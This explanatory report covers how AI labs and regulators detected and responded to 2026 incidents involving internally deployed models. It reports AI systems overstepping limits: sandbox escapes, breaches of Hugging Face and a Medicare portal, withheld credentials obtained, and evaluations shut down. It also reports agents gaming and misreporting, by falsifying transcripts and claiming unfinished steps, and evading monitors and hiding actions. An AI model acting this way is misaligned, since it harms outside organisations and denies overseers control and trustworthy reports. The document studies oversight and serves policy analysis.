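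The correction delay lasted hours, if stopping the models counts as a correction. Nobody outside the government can calculate the decision delay without knowing when officials first received the evidence that worried them. The order was a poor fit for a safety problem. If a model can help someone attack computer systems, American users can misuse it just as foreign users can. The models became unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic chose to cut off all its customers.

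Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in limiting the government's discretion, but the legal scholars Ramzanali and Lenhart cite make a similar criticism of regulation by presidential action. A statutory process would normally require the authority to state its reasons and let a court review them.

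Secrecy can be justified for a time, since publishing details of a dangerous capability may help people misuse it. An authority could still act first and give its reasons to a court or an independent reviewer within days. In June the restrictions ended through informal negotiations instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality. Such controls might help a company comply with a similar order, but they would not make its model safer.

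## New models used inside Anthropic and OpenAI before release

AI developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and sometimes before announcing them. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to widespread use by its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for very long tasks, withdrew it after it worked around its restrictions, and published an account in July. Both developers found serious faults that their tests had missed, and the public learned of those faults when the developers chose to report them.

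The oversight interval starts when a developer begins using a model for its own everyday work, so much of the interval can pass before any regulator has a reason to ask about the model.

### Why outsiders do not see internal use

After a product is released, signs of trouble emerge as customers complain, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by its developer produces no such signs. Researchers could measure Grok's output from public posts within a week, but nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same for Mythos Preview in March.

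Internal models can also be riskier to run than public versions built from the same base model. Developers often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may read the company's private code, change some of it, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. It may also change continuously through further training, without launch dates or version numbers to identify a fixed version for outside reviewers to examine.

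The correction delay should be short during internal use, because the users are employees whom the company can identify and it can withdraw the model from all of them at once. But these advantages help only after somebody has noticed a fault and decided to act.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older industries. Inspectors from the US nuclear regulator work on site at power plants and see monitoring data as it arrives. Drug companies must send the FDA their trial plans before they test a drug and their results as the trials proceed. Both regulators get information while the risks are still poorly understood. But a nuclear plant is a large, fixed installation, and it is much harder to define the boundaries of a model under development, so the comparison is more useful as an argument for early access than as a guide to how that access should work.

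### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave it to a few partners for defensive security work. The model had already been used inside the company before Anthropic made that decision.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use snapshots of earlier models (versions saved during training) as soon as the company judged them ready from tests run during training. This included using them in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model runs commands and edits files with limited supervision. Mythos Preview had improved so much in training that, for 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of these tools and restricted it to a small testing group. The company wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what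 its developer intends, would damage its own systems.

Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They held automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, then ran a variant in which they altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the session as a test. They checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous skills, and replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

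The team found no evidence that the model pursued consistent goals of its own. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks, and it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic lifted the block after its research leadership reviewed the findings.

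### What the 24 hours missed

Anthropic then observed "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model. One early version published an internal user's code on a public web page against that user's wishes. Another was told to end a single evaluation and, despite specific warnings to be careful, shut down all similar evaluations running at the company. In several cases, early versions obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases, they tried to conceal what they had done.

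During a behavioural test, an early version followed an instruction to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and notify the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic admits that when it first deployed the early versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. It had seen similar shortcuts during training but could not tell whether they would carry over to real work. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden aim. If so, the model's goals are less worrying, but the cancelled evaluations were still lost.

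In a later review, Anthropic gave several reasons why 24 hours of testing had not revealed the worst behaviour. Its automated tester could not easily imitate the very long working sessions in which the trouble occurred. A small testing group could not reproduce the variety of tasks that the whole staff would bring. The short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviours were rare, so testers would have needed very many sessions to see them.

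A simple calculation shows how much rarity matters. If a fault appears in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault appears in one session in 10,000, there is a 21% chance that it will appear at least once in Anthropic's standard automated audit, which runs 2,300 sessions on each model. Testers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. An audit designed to provoke bad behaviour will do better, but only if its sessions resemble those in which the fault occurs.

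Anthropic measured rates in this range or lower when the model was in use. The model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. A session contains many outputs, so these per-output rates cannot be applied directly to the example. A company with more computers can run more sessions in a day, but it still cannot finish a session that takes several days within a day.

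A low rate of faults is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. By Anthropic's measures, early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to misbehave than their predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff therefore used the new model more widely, often gave it more access and checked on it less often. It could also do more damage when it failed. The exposure calculation counts only affected decisions, so it would not include the greater damage from each failure.

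Anthropic found some of the incidents through an automated system that scans records of internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the system covered most but not all agentic use, and that researchers manually reviewed around 50 recorded sessions a week. The count of a few dozen incidents is therefore a minimum.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, and reports that the final version is greatly improved but not entirely free of the problem. It still considers the 24-hour review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It also plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and run more of them inside the tools staff use.

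### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's model could work on one problem for hours, days or weeks. The public first heard of it around May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong during limited internal use.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task that is also the subject of a public competition. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the competition's instructions, which were to submit results to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox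 and then submitted its work publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record entries cited the technique, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing the model. The leak did little harm and may have helped the competition, but it shows that a developer may be unable to retract what an internal model has published, even after withdrawing the model.

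In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the check. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

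OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests, and found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as a task went on.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

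OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases, but gives no numbers. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One case it rated low-severity was an attempt to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because the command timed out.

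OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards. When the monitor pauses a session, the user who assigned the task decides whether to continue. That user knows the work well enough to recognise a false alarm, but also has a reason to continue because they want the result.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's long-horizon model |
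|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | 24 February 2026 | date not published |
| First credible warning | date not published | date not published |
| Decision to act | several changes to training, undated | pause, undated |
| Correction in effect | largely, by 7 April 2026 | some weeks before 20 July 2026 |
| Developer's public account of the faults | 7 April 2026 | 20 July 2026 |

Outsiders can't calculate any of the three delays for either model. In the Dutch and Tesla cases, investigators eventually reconstructed the dates from records and complaints. For these two models, the developers hold all the records, and neither has published a full chronology. Anthropic took at most six weeks to produce an improved version, but that figure doesn't measure the time to effective oversight, because the people who judged the model worked for Anthropic.

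### The argument for iterative deployment

Both companies favour some form of iterative deployment, in which they give a model to a few users, monitor it and fix problems before widening access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never fully match real use. Using a model internally first can also protect the public from its faults. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI had measured the fault, whereas most of the problems with the long-horizon model were confined to the company.

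Testing is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In about 29% of its main behavioural test sessions, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was treating the session as a possible test. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that evaluation before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It recommends putting more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Repeated authorisation goes further than either company's practice, since permission to run a model would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

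The two cases are good evidence that use reveals faults existing tests miss, but weaker evidence that only use could have revealed them. OpenAI built useful tests once it knew what to look for, and Anthropic also plans to improve its testing. A few weeks of long sessions in a sealed copy of a company's systems might have exposed some of the same behaviour. But testers would first have had to think of trying this, and even Anthropic's testers, who had worried about long sessions in advance, could not reproduce them well. This is close to Collingridge's position that people should expect mistakes and make them easy to correct.

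On that view, how far a company limits the first stage matters a great deal. OpenAI describes its internal use as limited, while Anthropic went from a small testing group to widespread use after one day. A middle stage, in which perhaps 50 people used the model for two weeks on long tasks, would have delayed the benefits for everyone else but might have revealed the pattern with fewer incidents.

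Iterative deployment also depends on the developer noticing what goes wrong. The day after OpenAI published its account, it announced that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. In October it reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A monitored trial with no reported problems is therefore only moderate evidence that a model is behaving well.

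The argument is weakest on who bears the risk. An AI developer runs the trial, reads the results and, unlike the alderman in Amsterdam, profits from continuing. Some of the mistakes affect people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI was willing to pause, which counts in its favour, but its account gives no threshold at which it would have to pause again.

### When legal duties reach internal models

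Product law usually applies when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper examined how three laws and one US bill treat a model that is not yet on the market. Their analysis dates from January 2026, when the laws were new and authorities had hardly applied them.

| Law | Treatment of internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Appears to apply once a company puts a system into service for its own use | Unclear where exempt scientific research ends |
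| California's SB 53 | Names internal use explicitly | "Extensively", a term that triggers duties, has no definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Names internal use explicitly | Same undefined term; developers register, but not their internal models |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Enforcement starts only at external release | No enforcement against a model that stays inside |

The EU exemption covers systems that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research and development. A model that writes most of a company's software seems to fall outside it. A model that designs experiments for the next model is harder to classify, and a developer could describe much of its everyday work as research. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a provider must provide a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the main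 document is a general framework describing how the company manages risk.

California's law, signed in September 2025, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries about internal use. The summaries are confidential and give the developer's assessment of the risks without the underlying test data. The state cannot independently verify them. A model on Mythos Preview's timetable could also go from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries.

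The summaries could still be useful. A developer that has to describe its internal use every three months must at least keep track of it, and the state could compare these summaries with what the company later publishes. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar quarterly summaries but includes no such protection.

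Kwon and Casper describe the underlying problem as circular, because regulators need information to know where to look but can compel companies to disclose it only once they know where to look. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

Requiring a full report on every snapshot of a model would create pointless work, because a developer may produce many snapshots and most are not used for long. A duty to report that began when a model gained certain permissions, such as changing production code or starting training runs, would avoid much of this burden and would be easier to apply than one that depends on the word "extensively".

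General law can also apply to internal testing, but only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a state court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its caption does not cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the company admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

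The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, even a prosecutor with subpoena power had trouble learning what happened inside the company. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

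### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitment covers training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and it would benefit if this kind of testing expanded.

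Outside testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment. A test of the finished model also cannot show whether the company monitors all internal use or how it responds to a warning. The Mythos Preview case supports the argument, since nearly all the significant incidents involved versions that Anthropic had replaced by the time it announced the model.

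On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The choice of Accenture drew criticism. Anthropic says evaluators must be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Accenture can supply more staff than a small nonprofit, which helps at a company that produces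 more records than a few people can read, but it also has more to lose from a damaging report about a business partner.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, the day California sued. It names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each give the length of that group's pilot.

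| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale or form |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, including in internal deployment, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two assessments |
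| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

Apollo did not say when its work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit how much evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell when a result is incomplete.

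Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Staff often mention a problem to each other before anyone writes a report about it, so the lack of access to messages could lengthen the detection delay. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

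Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) takes a similar view of the gap between promise and practice, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Because access is voluntary, the companies can narrow it later. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public. The company still decides whether to stop using the model, so embedded evaluation may help detect faults sooner without giving an independent person the power to act on them.

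Oversight also relies on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A company has to protect trade secrets and security details, but regulators may need insiders to tell them what an organization is doing. An informant first told the Dutch data protection authority how the tax administration used nationality, while the administration was denying it.

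## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026, and the deadlines for reporting incidents

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and an agent used inside Meta exposed data. Most of these agents were being tested or trained, not used in released products. The best-documented cases are an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

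Although a test is not strictly full-scale deployment, the oversight interval is still a useful measure here because the developers ran very large numbers of agents, the agents affected organisations that had not agreed to take part, and nobody who could stop them noticed in time. These cases have no launch date, so the detection delay below is measured from the event itself.

### Five incidents

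| Developer and target | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, internal agent | March | within two hours | not established | not established |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | not established | not established | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | not established | not established | about 19 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
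| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. In the United States, the breach happened on 18 June.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach itself after 54 days and told the Australian government 29 days later. The public learned of it 97 days after the breach. In the other OpenAI case, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and had already published news of it when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, nine days after the attack began.

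Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, which happened during misconfigured tests, three to four months after the first one. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that in one case code from a model ran on 15 systems. Google took between 111 and 141 days to confirm its Gemini incident, depending on when in May it happened. It isn't clear whether the developers or their targets noticed these incidents first. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* describes the Gemini incident as the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but Anthropic's first breach happened a month earlier.

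The data in the Meta case was exposed for two hours, so somebody must have noticed within that time. It probably helped that Meta ran the agent on its own premises and did not have to find out whose it was.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

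Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

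Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) measured the scale of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or about one every six seconds, which was too fast for any human reviewer to follow as it happened.

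The investigators also found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents were apparently trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people, but the entries could also mislead an overseer who relies on such transcripts.

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but they did not examine the earlier incidents or how OpenAI responded.

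OpenAI's own account covers the weeks before the attack, when it had several chances to notice the problem.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders later responsible for incident response do not learn what it means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
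| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage that the agents caused | OpenAI takes the affected service offline and fixes weaknesses, then resumes testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the test and finds the link to Hugging Face the next day |

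Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The decision delay was about eight weeks if the late May observation counts as the first credible evidence, or 23 days if the 27 June alert does.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that OpenAI started in July, so stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the attack. But staff had learned two weeks before the attack that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. If the people who could suspend testing had understood this, they would have had a strong reason not to resume it on 7 July.

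According to OpenAI's technical report, the company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Four days later, on 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

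Released products carried a lower risk of this behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports treating a test differently from a product launch, but the most dangerous configuration also had the weakest supervision.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach. An internal agent without the safeguards of a public model had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

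The consequences were small, and the case matters more for how long Australia took to find out. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

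Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes almost 100 pages of government emails and messages about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, after a weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

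Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the hack on 24 September, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The documents show that government staff were by then worried OpenAI might disclose it first.

OpenAI's delays add up to weeks, compared with days for the agency. For the 29 days between its internal record and its email, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server that the server's owner did not know about. The agent had finished its task long before, and a notice could not have undone the breach, but it could have prevented someone else from using the same weakness.

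OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. A short warning that an agent had probably entered the portal would have let the agency start its own checks, though the company's aim was reasonable, since a vague warning wastes the recipient's time and may prove false. Kwon accepted that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

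He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Unlike Hugging Face, the agency had noticed nothing. In September, ministers had said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

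OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, for further incidents. The search uses some 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer can run such a search only if it has kept its records, and few organisations could afford one on this scale.

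### What the developers changed

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

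OpenAI also separated risky workloads from one another and from the internet, and extended automated monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

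A new incident tested these arrangements on 20 September. A research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool did not help, it exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

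The detection delay had fallen from 54 days in the Medicare case to a quarter of an hour. The rest of the response took much longer, well over the 30-minute limit if OpenAI classed the alert as severe. At their average rate, the agents in the Hugging Face case could have exchanged more than 1,500 messages in less than three hours of continued access.

OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but did not plan to resume training the model involved. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

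According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's most advanced models now train in offline environments, without live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models search for ways out of these environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI says it used to strengthen its defences before training resumed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

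Anthropic made similar changes on a smaller scale. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that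 is hard to predict.

According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team would write the case, covering the model's training, containment and monitoring. Another employee would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

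These rules address the mistakes of June and July fairly directly. On 27 June the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Automatic pauses and individual vetoes would stop a run unless people agreed to continue it. OpenAI would also have to reconsider a run if a new weakness undermined the safety case, and to tell affected third parties as soon as possible.

The weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see the documents, and auditors would have enough access to check them, but neither would have a regulator's power to refuse permission.

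By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal deployments with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards. The embedded evaluators who began work that autumn may be able to judge how rigorous the safety cases are, but no law yet requires OpenAI to submit the cases for approval.

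### When the reporting clock starts

Several laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

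Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

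All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happens. The table applies them to the Medicare case, assuming that each rule covered the breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
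| California SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, general limit | 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| OpenAI's actual notice to Australia | | 10 September | 83 |

Even the strictest rule, New York's three-day limit, would have cut only 26 of the 83 days, leaving the 54 days before OpenAI knew and the three allowed for reporting. Shortening California's limit from 15 days to one would bring the report forward by two weeks but would not reduce those 54 days. The federal crash-reporting order for cars also does not shorten the time before a company learns of an incident.

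A reporting deadline that ran from the incident itself would look stricter, but it could pass before the developer knew about the incident. Fifteen days from the Medicare breach was 4 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI had documented it. Developers would be liable for every incident they failed to notice, which would give them a strong reason to monitor their agents. But the rule would also punish a careful company whose agent did something that no reasonable monitoring system could have detected.

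Under the present approach, the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a developer that never searches its records. OpenAI sent more than 100 awkward notifications after its review, and a competitor that did not look would have had none to send. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of not looking by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the records within a set time.

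SB 53 does not define "discovery", so it is unclear when the reporting deadline starts. In the Hugging Face case, an internal team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, on-call staff traced an alert to the tests on 27 June, and the company linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. If an employee's knowledge counts as discovery, a large company could miss the deadline before its managers hear of the problem. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, slow internal communication extends the deadline. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the link, so even a 72-hour limit starting then would not have led to an earlier warning.

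### Incidents that the laws may not cover

The Medicare breach probably did not have to be reported under SB 53 at all. The law's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
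- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

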